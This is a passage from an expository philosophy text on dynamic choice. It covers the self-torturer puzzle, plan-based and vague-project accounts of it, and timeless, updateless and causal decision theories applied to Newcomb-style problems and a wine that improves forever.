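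The settings are so close together that he can't feel the difference between one and the next. At the start of each week, he can check this by trying any settings he likes before the dial returns to where it was. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and at 1,000 he would gladly give back all $10 million to be rid of the device. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) points out that the pain could ruin his life without ever being very intense, because it would never stop.

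### A loop with a thousand steps

At every setting below the top, the man prefers the next one up, which feels the same and pays $10,000 more. But he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a loop:

setting 0 < setting 1 < … < setting 999 < setting 1,000 < setting 0

Here "<" means that he likes the setting on its left less than the one on its right. Suppose he plans to stop at 300. When he gets there, 301 feels no worse, so he decides to take one more step and then stop. The next week he has the same reason to take another. If he goes on like this, he reaches the top after about nineteen years.

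A deadline would give the owner of the wine a best plan, but the self-torturer has no best plan even with a top setting. He is more like Jay with his three job offers, because whichever setting he picks, he prefers another. Quinn thought most people were in a similar position. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes a passage in which he mentions one more bite of food, one more puff of a cigarette, and the link between "pleasurable moments of idleness and wasted lives".

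Foresight can stop the self-torturer, but where he stops depends, oddly, on where the dial ends. Suppose he thinks the money makes up for any rise of up to 100 settings, but not for a larger one. From 900 or above, he would go on to 1,000. At 899, going on would mean a rise of 101 settings, so he would stop. Knowing this, he would go on to 899 from any of the hundred settings below it, but at 798 he would stop. If he keeps working backwards, he finds that he will stop at 91, with $910,000. But if the dial went up to 1,010, the same reasoning would stop him at 0, with nothing. Similarly, the day on which a sophisticated Akerlof sends his parcel depends on the deadline.

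### Whether one of the steps is a mistake

Perhaps at least one of the steps is a bad bargain, although he can't feel which. Going from 0 to 1,000 harms him more than the $10 million benefits him. If the harm of the whole climb is the sum of the harms of each step, then the average step does him more harm than good, so at least one step must. On this view he has misjudged one of his preferences, and the loop is an error.

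Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997) suggested how the self-torturer might detect the extra harm. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) describes their proposal, in which he tries each setting many times and labels how it feels. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time, and the next setting up 96 and 4 per cent. Some neighbouring settings must differ in this way, since he labels the bottom of the dial differently from the top. Arntzenius and McCarthy conclude that he should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and that the money will eventually stop making up for it.

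Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that the self-torturer must be able to tell some neighbouring settings apart by indirect means. But he may care only about how he feels now, not about how often he would use a certain word. They also think the puzzle remains if he can just barely feel each step. It seems reasonable to accept a large sum for a slight increase in pain and still refuse to live in agony, however large the sum.

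Tenenbaum and Raffman test the idea that one particular step is a bad bargain by imagining Barry, who has mild chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make his back worse by an amount he can't feel. Surely he may accept, even if his pain now matches some setting at which the self-torturer ought to stop. If the step from that setting were a bad bargain, it would be bad for Barry too. They call their principle "non-segmentation", meaning that the self-torturer must stop before the end of the series but may take any one step if he faces it on its own.

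In another of their examples, each cigarette has the same independent chance of causing cancer, say 1 in 100,000. Someone who smokes twenty a day for thirty years smokes 219,000 cigarettes and has about an 89 per cent chance of getting cancer. If her preferences are stable and each cigarette gives her the same pleasure, she faces the same trade-off each time, so under standard theory she can rationally smoke only all of them or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman think she could reasonably smoke a few and then quit.

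A defender of standard theory can accept all this and say that Barry should refuse the money if his pain is at the wrong level, and that the smoker should never start. This is consistent, but it means giving up judgements that most people would make without hesitation.

### Stopping where one planned to

Quinn accepted the man's preferences and advised him to plan. Before the first step, he should choose a setting that combines plenty of money with bearable pain, and stop when he gets there. White quotes Quinn's principle that "a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all facts (including facts about preferences) still binds". The man knew from the start that at 300 he would prefer 301, so he learns nothing on getting there that would justify a new plan. Quinn recognised that this conflicts with the usual theory, which doesn't allow a person to pass up something he prefers, all things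 considered.

Michael Bratman supports plans for more general reasons. People have limited time and attention, so they can't decide afresh at every moment what to do. They also have projects that take months and involve others. A woman who has decided to visit her sister in June can book a train and ask for time off only if her decision is likely to stand. Bratman therefore thinks rationality favours keeping to a plan as long as there is nothing wrong with it.

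The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the benefit with John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. Abraham could reasonably set out for the mountain, and he could reasonably turn back when he reaches the foot of it. But turning back then is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. He would have avoided this outcome if he had kept to a plan, either to sacrifice Isaac or to stay home.

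For cases of temptation, Bratman adds a "no-regret" condition. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare states it in two parts: if the agent kept to the plan, she would be glad of it at the end, and if she didn't, she would regret it. When the self-torturer reaches 300, he should ask what will happen if he goes on. Bratman thinks he can reasonably expect to slide all the way to 1,000, because if he abandons this decision he has little reason to think he will keep a later one. He would regret that, so he should stop. (The woman with the toxin needn't drink it, since she would hardly regret being rich and well.)

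Tenenbaum and Raffman question the prediction. Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26. He has more money than he planned and feels no worse, so it's hard to see what he did wrong. If he is rational, he also has good reason to expect to stop before the top, because he knows how bad the top is.

Bratman may not need such a firm prediction. Suppose the man would give up $2 million to avoid sliding from 300 to the top. Then even a 1 in 200 chance that one extra step would start the slide would cancel out the $10,000. Many people know from experience that a single exception carries a larger risk than that. But someone who has always managed to stop in time would have no such reason to keep to his plan.

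The condition also works less well for the wine. An owner who drinks it in year 10 might wish she had waited one more year. If she never drinks it, she never reaches a last day on which she can regret waiting. In every later year, she still has a better bottle than she had in year 10.

Robert Nozick proposed that after ten comfortable steps, the self-torturer might come to see the next step as a symbol of all the later ones. If he lets that meaning count in his decision, he will be as reluctant to take one more step as to take them all. This remedy doesn't require him to predict that one more step would lead to the rest.

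According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman moved away, in work from 2014 and 2018, from the idea that a rational person sometimes acts against her present preferences. He suggests that when rationality calls for keeping to a plan, there may also be rational pressure to change the preference that conflicts with it. The self-torturer would then come to prefer stopping at 300 to going on to 301. Like a Jay who no longer wants the dull job, he would escape the loop only by giving up one of the preferences that formed it.

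### Refusing to reopen the question

Richard Holton focuses more on when a person starts to reconsider than on when she acts. On his account, a resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to resist desires she expects to have later. He thinks she shows weakness of will if she is too quick to reopen and revise it.

The more familiar view is that weakness of will means acting against one's judgement of what is best. Holton's account also covers people whose judgement changes with their desires. After one episode, the woman with the television may sincerely think it would be best to watch another. If she reconsiders, she will decide to watch it without acting against her judgement. Holton thinks it can be rational for her not to reconsider, because a habit of not reconsidering resolutions when tempted serves people well.

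This partly fits the self-torturer. Each week's free trial gives him a chance to reconsider but no new information, so he has no good reason to reopen his decision to stop at 300. But his judgement, unlike the viewer's, is perfectly steady. If he did reconsider, he would correctly conclude that he prefers 301, as he knew he would. So he can't explain his refusal to reconsider by saying he doesn't trust his judgement.

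Hinchman (2017) states the general difficulty. An intention is supposed to make it rational for someone to follow through, even if she would drop it if she reconsidered. But it seems that the self who acts should settle what is rational at that time. Hinchman criticises both Holton and Bratman on this point, and holds that when someone commits herself, she expects her later self to be "swept along" by a story she is taking part in. This may describe how people keep their resolutions, but the self-torturer could be swept along by a story about his growing fortune just as easily as by one about the man who stopped at 300.

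### Whether deciding can create a reason

Before the man chose 300, he had no more reason to stop there than at 299 or 301. If choosing 300 gave him a reason to stop there, it seems that people can create reasons from nothing, and that even a foolish act becomes more reasonable once someone has decided on it. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma raises the related worry that if old plans could count against what a person now prefers, the "dead hand of the past" would move that person.

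Bratman can answer that the man's reason comes from the regret he expects, and that the plan matters only because abandoning it would make a slide more likely. This seems right, but it makes the plan less important than it first appeared, because a man who reached 300 without any plan could also foresee that he would regret sliding to the top.

White's main objection to plan-based accounts concerns that man, who expects to stop before the pain gets too bad but takes the money every week and ends up at 1,000. He hasn't broken any rule about revising plans, because he never had a plan. White argues that failing to plan can't be what was wrong with going to the top either, because we can imagine another man who makes no plan and still stops in good time. Even if the second man should have planned, he has avoided the much worse mistake.

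White proposes that we judge the man by the plans he could reasonably have made at the start, whether or not he made any. Nobody could reasonably have planned to stop at 1,000. Since these plans are hypothetical, the man can't be creating a reason just by deciding something. To explain why plans that nobody made should have any authority, White describes the conditions under which someone's past choices can limit what it is rational for him to do now. He therefore rejects separability, as McClennen did. The man at 300 has to consider the 300 steps he has already taken, while Barry, who feels the same pain but faces only one offer, may take the money.

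### Projects that no single step decides

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer needs no plan, real or hypothetical. In their view he has a vague project, which is to live a life relatively free of pain. They explain the idea with someone who is writing a book:

1. To finish it, she has to work on it at many different moments.
2. She could skip any one of those moments and still finish.
3. Often there is something else she would rather do.
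4. If she did something else every time she preferred to, she would never finish.
5. She would rather work on it at every opportunity than not write it at all.

One Sunday, she is sitting on her porch with the newspaper. She thinks of reading one more article but goes back to work, only because the book needs writing. Once the book is finished, she can see that reading one more article would have made no difference. Still, she has no reason to regret going back to work, and doing so wasn't irrational.

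To explain why, Tenenbaum and Raffman use only the familiar principle that a rational person takes the means her ends require. Her end requires her to work on the book often enough over the whole period, but not on any particular afternoon, since she can miss any one of them and still finish. But she could never work often enough if she always had to do what looked best at the moment. So it must be rationally permissible for her to work on the book even when she would rather read, though not when someone she loves is in a burning building.

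They contrast the author with a man who wants to buy milk on his way home and will pass seven shops. He can skip any six of them, but if he has passed six, he must go into the seventh. The author never reaches a point where writing becomes necessary.

The self-torturer has two such projects, since he also wants to make enough money. To avoid pain, he may rationally refuse any offer, but if he refused them all he would get no money. He is rational if he ends up with enough money and acceptably little pain. If he goes to 1,000, his conduct as a whole is irrational, although no single step was. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality". To explain how he could know when to stop, they compare him with someone who takes a break from writing a memo to surf the web. One more second online never matters, yet people usually stop soon enough without having set an exact time.

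Arntzenius and colleagues had rejected such verdicts on whole sequences because they thought the verdicts couldn't motivate anyone at a single step. The permission is a partial answer to this objection. A man who wants to stop at 300 for the sake of a life without much pain can do so, and it isn't irrational for him to pass up $10,000. But he never has to use the permission, just as Eve, under Meacham's rule, may refuse any piece of the apple but never has to.

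The account also has a grim consequence. Tenenbaum and Raffman say that a project gives no permission once it can no longer be completed. A dying woman who has written only a few pages of a book she can't finish has no permission to spend her last hours typing. By the same reasoning, once the self-torturer has gone far enough to ruin his life for good, he seems to have no reason to turn down the rest of the money.

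Tenenbaum first used the example of the book in a 2010 essay on procrastination. In 2020 he developed the idea into a general theory of instrumental rationality, which treats the ends people pursue over long periods as more basic than their preferences at each moment. On this view, a procrastinator may waste a year without acting irrationally in any single hour.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's case against standard theory fails if vague projects merely give rise to the sorites paradox. In this ancient paradox, taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but if one keeps going there is no heap left. On one well-known solution, a particular grain does make the difference, but nobody can know which. The self-torturer would then be making an ordinary decision under uncertainty,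 with some chance at each step of passing the point where his life becomes unacceptable.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer has to decide at each step whether the money makes up for a little more pain, as well as trying to find where bearable pain ends. Elson thinks this reply is ineffective in his case and doesn't extend to most other vague projects.

The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) doubts that people have such projects. It calls it strange to aim at a book that is vaguely good enough, and it treats our interest in avoiding pain as a matter of degree. If so, an extra hour of work makes the book slightly better, and an extra step on the dial makes life slightly worse. The argument that the harms add up would then apply again, and so would its unwelcome verdict on Barry.

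### When a plan is needed to avoid self-defeat

Chrisoula Andreou gives plans a smaller role than Bratman does. She thinks a presumption in favour of keeping to an earlier intention exists only where a person needs it to avoid defeating her own ends. Abraham needs it because he could otherwise end up with something worse than he could have had. The self-torturer needs it if he would otherwise go to the highest setting. But if someone can avoid defeating her ends in other ways, having once intended to do something doesn't count in favour of doing it. This largely avoids the bootstrapping objection.

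Andreou's view needs a basis for calling the top of the dial a defeat. The man's preferences can't provide one, because they form a loop in which every setting is worse than some other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreou (2023) argues that a rational choice must also fit how a person appraises her options. The self-torturer can find setting 300 acceptable and setting 1,000 unacceptable, even though he prefers some other setting to each. Tenenbaum and Raffman rely on a similar judgement when they say that he must end up with an acceptable amount of money and pain. They disagree with Andreou about whether he should treat 300 as special once he has chosen it.

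### Temptation and what a person really wants

The self-torturer's preferences stay the same, while the television viewer's change after one episode. Thoma thinks this difference defeats arguments that resisting temptation is part of the best way of deciding. Gauthier's argument works best for two farmers who each need help with the harvest. If the farmer whose field ripens first can sincerely promise to return the favour, both do better by preferences that never change. The viewer has no such fixed standard, because her preferences before the first episode favour a way of deciding that makes her stop after it, but her preferences afterwards favour one that lets her watch a second.

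Gauthier also proposed that she consider her preferences about more distant choices. Even when she is tempted, she would like to watch only one episode tomorrow. But Thoma points out that her present preferences would be even better satisfied if she made an exception today and was strict from tomorrow on. The idea of pursuing one's ends doesn't rule this out. Akerlof put off sending his parcel for months by reasoning the same way.

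Thoma raises a similar dilemma for McClennen's idea of a bargain between selves. If the later self is a separate person, she never agreed to the bargain. If she is the same person, she has simply changed her mind. When a farmer comes to dislike his neighbour and no longer wants help with his harvest, the neighbour would be wrong to cite their old agreement and insist on helping.

Thoma's preferred standard is a person's more basic desires, and by that standard the viewer has an ordinary reason to switch off. The same standard sometimes favours giving in. Thoma borrows an example from Andreou, in which a woman has firmly decided to give birth without an epidural but asks for one during labour. Her desire during labour may be a better guide to what she cares about than her earlier resolution.

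A resolution can still help when a person's desires leave more than one ranking open. Suppose the viewer's desires for entertainment and for finished work don't determine whether one episode or two would be better, but do determine that one is better than none. If she switches between the two permissible rankings, she may end up watching nothing, which is worse than watching one. Keeping to either ranking prevents this. Abraham's case has the same structure.

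An appeal to basic desires gives a less definite answer for the self-torturer. He wants to gain money and avoid pain, and he hasn't forgotten either desire. These desires clearly count against going all the way to 1,000, but they don't determine whether he should stop at 300 or 301. So unlike the viewer, he still has to choose a stopping point that his desires don't single out.

### Three men with the same dial

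The accounts agree that the self-torturer should take some of the money and stop before the pain gets too bad. They disagree about three men who behave slightly differently.

| What he does | Quinn and Bratman | Tenenbaum and Raffman | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to stop at 300 but stops at 301 | He was wrong to drop the plan (for Bratman, if he should have expected to regret it) | He did nothing wrong | He did nothing wrong if he could reasonably have planned on 301 |
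| Makes no plan and stops at 300 | He broke no rule about plans | He did nothing wrong | He did nothing wrong |
| Makes no plan and goes to 1,000 | He broke no rule about plans | His conduct as a whole was irrational, but no single step was | He passed every setting at which he could reasonably have planned to stop |

The man who stops at 301 is the main difficulty for Quinn and Bratman, because they have to criticise him for getting a result he prefers and can easily live with. The man who goes to 1,000 without a plan is also a difficulty for them, since their rules about plans don't explain his mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman handle both men well, but they can't forbid anyone to take the next step.

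In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore tries to keep the idea that only the self-torturer's preferences matter. He argues that, at every step, going on may satisfy those preferences better than stopping, and yet sometimes not be what the man ought to do.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's definition of a vague project doesn't quite cover the owner of the wine. An author has to write on many days, and the self-torturer has to refuse the offer every week, but the owner needs to drink the wine only once. She is more like the man buying milk would be if the shops on his road never ended and each sold slightly better milk than the one before. He would never reach a last shop, so he would never have to go in. If Tenenbaum and Raffman's reasoning extends to her, she may drink the wine in any year that is good enough, and if she never drinks it, she has gone wrong without making a mistake in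 any particular year.

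## Choosing a whole policy from a timeless standpoint

Waiting one more year is never a mistake for the owner of the wine, but waiting every year leaves her with nothing. She could avoid this by evaluating one rule for all the years instead of each year's choice separately. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory work in roughly this way. Dai assembled his theory in 2009 from ideas discussed on the web forum LessWrong, because he thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish the details of his own soon. Both theories apply to puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which someone else can predict an agent's choice.

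### One computation in several places

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows exactly how they are built but hasn't done the multiplication can't say what either will show. If she learns that the one on Mars shows 56,088, she expects the same number on Venus. Neither calculator can affect the other, but both results depend on the same product, which she didn't know.

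A person's decision can be linked to distant events in the same way. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates a player, Andy, at seven o'clock, and Andy chooses at eight. Andy and the simulation carry out the same computation, so they will reach the same answer. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) therefore has Andy choose as if he were settling the output of that computation wherever it runs. For each possible output, he works out how good the world would be if the computation returned it everywhere, and he chooses the output with the best result. If the output is "both boxes", the simulation took both and the closed box is empty. Andy therefore takes one box, because the closed box contains $1 million if the output is "one box".

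The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If the predictor is right about 90 per cent of players of each kind, those who take one box get $900,000 on average and those who take both get $101,000.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. But if he could irrevocably commit himself before the prediction, he would commit to taking one. Yudkowsky connects this with McClennen's view that resolute people do better than sophisticated ones because they don't have to spend resources on committing themselves. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks a way of deciding that never requires resoluteness is better still.

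The causal theorist can deny that this makes him dynamically inconsistent, on the grounds that his preferences never reverse. He always prefers $1,001,000 to $1 million, and he values an early resolution only because it also gets the box filled. Yudkowsky answers that a player who takes one box gets the same money whether he decided last week or on the spot. He argues that if the timing of a decision makes no difference to the outcome, paying to decide early is a sign of inconsistency.

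Yudkowsky also charges causal theorists with reflective inconsistency, and this charge is harder to deny. A causal theorist who expected to face Newcomb's problem would want to change how he makes decisions, if he could. Yudkowsky adds that this isn't always a fault. If a powerful being threatened to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chose between two boxes by alphabetical order, any sensible agent would want to start choosing that way. Yudkowsky therefore counts reflective inconsistency as a fault only in problems like Newcomb's, where the outcome depends on what the agent chooses or would choose, and not on how it reaches its choice.

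### Choosing an answer for every situation

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The agent considers what would follow from each possible output, everywhere the program runs on that input. Unusually, it doesn't first use the input to revise its beliefs about which world it is in, so it still cares about possibilities that the input seems to have ruled out.

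Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the predictor is always right. An agent that would pay ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, or $5,050 on average. One that would refuse has $100 either way.

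Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money. According to LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory, causal and evidential decision theorists would both then refuse to pay, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. Dai's agent pays because it still gives tails a weight of one half.

The agent still uses what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent states the probability of red before each draw. The best rule for predicting from past draws is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After red, red and white, the agent answers 3/7, as would someone who revises her beliefs in the ordinary way.

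Dai's first version had a flaw, which LessWrong's entry illustrates with another coin flip. The agent sees how the coin landed and chooses $10 or $20, but it gets the money only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If it expects that it would have chosen $10 after tails, its best choice after heads is also $10. An agent that considers one input at a time can therefore end up with $10. Dai's corrected version chooses a whole policy at once, which here means a choice for heads and a choice for tails. Of the four possible policies, always choosing $20 is worth $20, always choosing $10 is worth $10, and the other two are worth nothing, so the agent chooses $20 whatever it sees.

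Updateless theory also does not require every later choice to be the best one when it is made, whereas sophisticated choice does. In another of the entry's examples, Alice says that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. After a theft, carrying out the threat would only make her worse off, so a sophisticated Alice would not do it, and Bob could count on that. According to updateless theory, it is rational for her to be someone who would carry it out, as long as Bob is unlikely to steal from such people, because then she will seldom have to.

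### The wine as a choice of policy

The wine's quality at step t is 1 − (1/2)^t, and its owner can first drink it at step 0, when it is still worth nothing. The calculations for the wine from here on extend Yudkowsky's and Dai's rules to a new case, so the results should not be attributed to either of them.

A policy specifies whether the owner drinks the wine at each step if she still has it, so only the first "drink" matters. A policy on which she first drinks at step 10 is worth about 0.999, while "always wait" is worth 0. An owner who decides step by step never compares these values. If she chooses among whole policies instead, she rejects "always wait" because any policy on which she first drinks after step 0 is worth more.

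She can also reject endless replanning. A resolute owner who planned to drink in year 10 needed a further rule against switching to year 20 when year 10 arrived. Someone who chooses among policies doesn't need that rule, because "Whenever a planned date comes, pick a date ten years later" is itself a policy. If she follows it, she waits at every step, so it is also worth 0.

Suppose instead that she can't tell one step from another, perhaps because she has lost count of the years. The same computation then runs on the same input at every step, so it returns the same answer. If the answer is "drink", she drinks at step 0, and if it is "wait", she never drinks. Either way she gets nothing. She does better by drinking at random, with some fixed probability p at each step.

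The probability that she drinks at step t is p(1 − p)^t, and the wine is then (1/2)^t short of its upper limit of 1. On average, she falls short of the limit by

p + p(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − p)²/4 + … = 2p/(1 + p)

because each term is (1 − p)/2 times the one before. So for any p above 0, the policy is worth

1 − 2p/(1 + p) = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

| Chance of drinking at each step | Average number of steps waited | Expected value |
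|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.998 |
| 0 | she waits forever | 0 |

(The earlier plan of tossing a coin each year was worth 2/3 because it began in year 1, when the wine was already worth 1/2.)

The formula doesn't apply at p = 0, where it would give a value of 1. She is certain to drink the wine eventually if p is above 0, but she never drinks it if p is 0. So the value climbs towards 1 as p shrinks, then drops to 0 at p = 0, the usual jump at the limit.

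A sophisticated owner can't follow a policy of this kind, because whenever the random outcome is to drink, she does better to ignore it once and follow the policy from the next step on. An owner who has lost count can't ignore it just once, because whatever she decides now she decides at every step, and ignoring it at every step is worth 0.

If she has a calendar, choosing at random when to drink is a poor way to wait. With p at 0.1, she waits nine steps and gets 0.82 on average, whereas waiting until step 9 would get her 0.998. The random policy does worse because it gives her a 10 per cent chance of drinking at step 0, when the wine is worth nothing, and a 9 per cent chance of drinking at step 1, when it is worth 0.5.

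### Whether one year's answer settles the next

An owner with a calendar has a different input every year, since she knows what year it is, so it is less clear which choices her computation determines. Yudkowsky discusses two people, Mary and Norman, who each work out whether to chew gum. He counts them as running the same computation if they differ only in that one asks about Mary and the other about Norman. One could say the same about the owner in different years, since she always compares drinking now with drinking later. In that case she can't drink in year 10 without also having drunk in year 9, and she is no better off than the owner who lost count.

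If the owner's decision each year is a separate computation, her answer in year 10 has no bearing on her answer in year 11, and timeless decision theory helps her no more than causal decision theory does. Eve was in this position in the no-influence case. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists the treatment of computations that are only uncertainly correlated as an unfinished part of the theory, so it isn't yet clear how the theory applies to the owner.

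Dai's first version, which answers one input at a time, does a little better. Suppose the owner expects to answer "drink" in year 10 and "wait" in every other year. These answers fit together, because changing any one of them would not improve the outcome as judged from the start. She would get worse wine if she drank in an earlier year, and none if she waited in year 10. Her answers after year 10 make no difference, because the bottle will be empty.

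A sophisticated owner couldn't accept them, because she would also ask what to do if she somehow reached year 11 with the wine undrunk, and waiting forever is a bad answer. Once she stops requiring a good answer to that question, as Alice did with her threat, she has a consistent prediction of her own behaviour after all.

In fact she has one for every year. Expecting to drink only in year 1 is just as consistent, although it gets her only half of the wine's potential value. She can be stuck there just as the other agent was stuck with $10. Choosing a whole policy solves this, because she can compare year 1 with year 10 directly. It also makes the question about linked computations less pressing, since a policy already includes her answer for every year.

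But the owner has no best policy to select. Drinking in year 11 is better than drinking in year 10, and a stopping chance of 0.001 is better than one of 0.01. Yudkowsky describes an ideal agent, Gloria, who picks a kind of decision that no other kind outperforms and then acts on it. Gloria could not do this with the wine, because every policy is outperformed by another. If the owner looks for a better policy each time she finds a good one, she keeps postponing the choice of a policy, and the wine stays undrunk.

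She therefore needs a fixed rule for choosing one, such as taking the earliest year in which the wine is worth at least 0.98, which is year 6. She also has to keep using that rule. If she raised the standard to 0.999 when year 6 came, she would wait until year 10, and could raise it again then.

### Resolutions nobody made

In year 6 this owner behaves just like a resolute one who had planned to drink then, but only the resolute owner drinks because she adopted a plan. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that McClennen's agents benefit only from resolutions they have made. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a player first hears of the prediction after the predictor has made it. A resolute player has made no resolution by then, so he takes both boxes, while a timeless player takes one.

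A theory that doesn't require actual resolutions can also criticise the self-torturer who went all the way to 1,000 without making a plan. His policy was to take the money every week, and he could have seen at the start that it was bad.

Unlike the owner's preferences, Akerlof's change over time, and choosing whole policies doesn't by itself help him. Each day, the policy he likes best is still to send the parcel the next day. If he chose from a standpoint that favoured no particular day, he would not give extra weight to today's effort, and sending the parcel at once would be best. But asking him to take that standpoint amounts to telling him to give up his bias, which needs a separate argument.

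Treating one's choice as linked to other people's can look like evidential decision theory, and LessWrong's entry describes Dai's theory as leaning that way. Yudkowsky uses a case called Newcomb's Soda to distinguish evidential reasoning from his own. Subjects drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One soda gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and they will later receive $1 million for having drunk it. The other gives them an unconscious desire for vanilla and earns them nothing. They then choose an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

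On those figures, choosing chocolate has an expected value of $900,000 and choosing vanilla $101,000, so an evidential decision theorist eats chocolate. Yet if she could commit before drinking the soda, she would commit to vanilla, because the expected value would then be $501,000 for vanilla and $500,000 for chocolate. A timeless agent eats vanilla whether or not it can commit beforehand, because its computation played no part in determining which soda it got.

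An owner of the wine who follows evidential decision theory might have a different reason to stop waiting. Suppose she thinks that if she waits in year 10, she will wait forever with probability q. Waiting is then worth less than 1 − q, and drinking is worth 1 − 1/1,024, so she should drink if q is at least 1/1,024. This minimum halves each year. But her reasoning relies on a prediction about herself, as Bratman's advice to the self-torturer did. Someone selecting a policy doesn't need the prediction, because "always wait" is worth 0 however unlikely she is to follow it.

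### Acting against what one knows, and what one controls

An updateless agent sometimes has to act as if it didn't know something it knows. Greene discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player sees what is in both boxes before choosing. Some people would still take only the $1 million they can see and leave the $1,000 behind. Greene reports that Arntzenius has called such people "insane". Anyone who pays in counterfactual mugging is open to the same charge, since she hands $100 to someone she knows will never give her anything for it.

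The wine's owner is easier to defend, because she learns nothing new over the years and so doesn't have to disregard any knowledge. But in year 6 she does have to pass up the better wine she could have in year 7, and one can ask why the value of a policy should matter to her then.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a blog post about a book by Arif Ahmed, that an agent directly controls only her present choice. He thinks she should treat her later acts like those of another person, and that how well she would do by following a plan she can't carry out all at once is irrelevant to what she should do now.

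His example, from Ahmed, has two stages. In the first, a player can take either a closed box alone or the closed box and a second box known to be empty. A predictor has put $100 in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that one. In the second stage, before anyone opens the closed box, the player must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

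| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A causal decision theorist compares the plans within each column, since she can't change the prediction. Both plans with a bet on "right" are dominated. Taking one box and betting "right" is worse in each column than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" is worse than taking one and betting "wrong". But when it is time to bet, she is nearly certain that the predictor got it right, so she bets "right". She can therefore expect to carry out a plan that she would have rejected when comparing whole plans.

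Schwarz doesn't think this counts against causal decision theory. On the version he prefers, the player takes one box, bets "right" and collects $125. She would have collected $175 if she had chosen differently at both stages, but she could not choose both acts at either stage.

Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021) adds the option of tossing a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee. A causal decision theorist who had to fix her whole plan in advance could then settle only on tossing the coin and betting "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. If she makes the two choices separately, she still gets $125, so being able to fix a whole plan can leave an agent poorer.

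Timeless decision theory avoids this result because it treats a plan as settling what the predictor foresaw. Scored this way, taking one box and betting "right" is worth $125. The other three plans in the table are worth $75, $25 and −$25, and the one with the coin is still worth $75. The agent picks the $125 plan and has no reason to depart from it at either stage. In this example, the causal theorist's plan differs from her step-by-step choices because she holds the prediction fixed when she compares plans.

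The wine suits Schwarz's argument better, because it involves no prediction and the owner still wants to depart from any plan she picks. But his formal results are for finite sequences, and one of them assumes that an agent always knows what she would do after each of her present options. A sophisticated owner of the wine can't consistently know that. The value of waiting in year 6 depends on what she would do afterwards, so she can't decide whether to drink by considering only what she controls now. Schwarz could reply that some endless problems have no rational solution. Still, the owner can't use his advice, and if she selects a policy she at least gets to drink the wine.

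### Beliefs from before the evidence

If an agent judges policies by its initial beliefs, its choice can depend heavily on what those beliefs were. Greene raises this difficulty for Meacham's rule, under which an agent does what she would initially have bound herself to do. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem made the prediction at noon on 1 July 2017. For a causal theorist, binding herself to take one box helps only if she does it before then. So she has to ask how likely it was, before she had any evidence, that she would find herself living before that time.

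Greene thinks this probability may be impossible to specify. If it is below about 1 in 1,000, following the rule means taking both boxes, because such a small chance of gaining $1 million isn't worth giving up $1,000. He suggests that functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, might solve the problem, because it is based on the output of the agent's decision function and not the agent's place in time.

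An agent that is also unsure about mathematics has to decide how much thinking to do before it selects a policy. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) gives his agent a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting rough beliefs to select a policy. The policy then determines how the agent uses the better beliefs from a much longer run.

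In a version of counterfactual mugging where a hard calculation replaces the coin, this agent learns to pay as long as it selects its policy before it could have worked out the answer. If it selects too early, its beliefs are too crude for it to distinguish good policies from bad ones. Demski calls his method a "dirty hack" and has no principled way to choose when the agent should select its policy.

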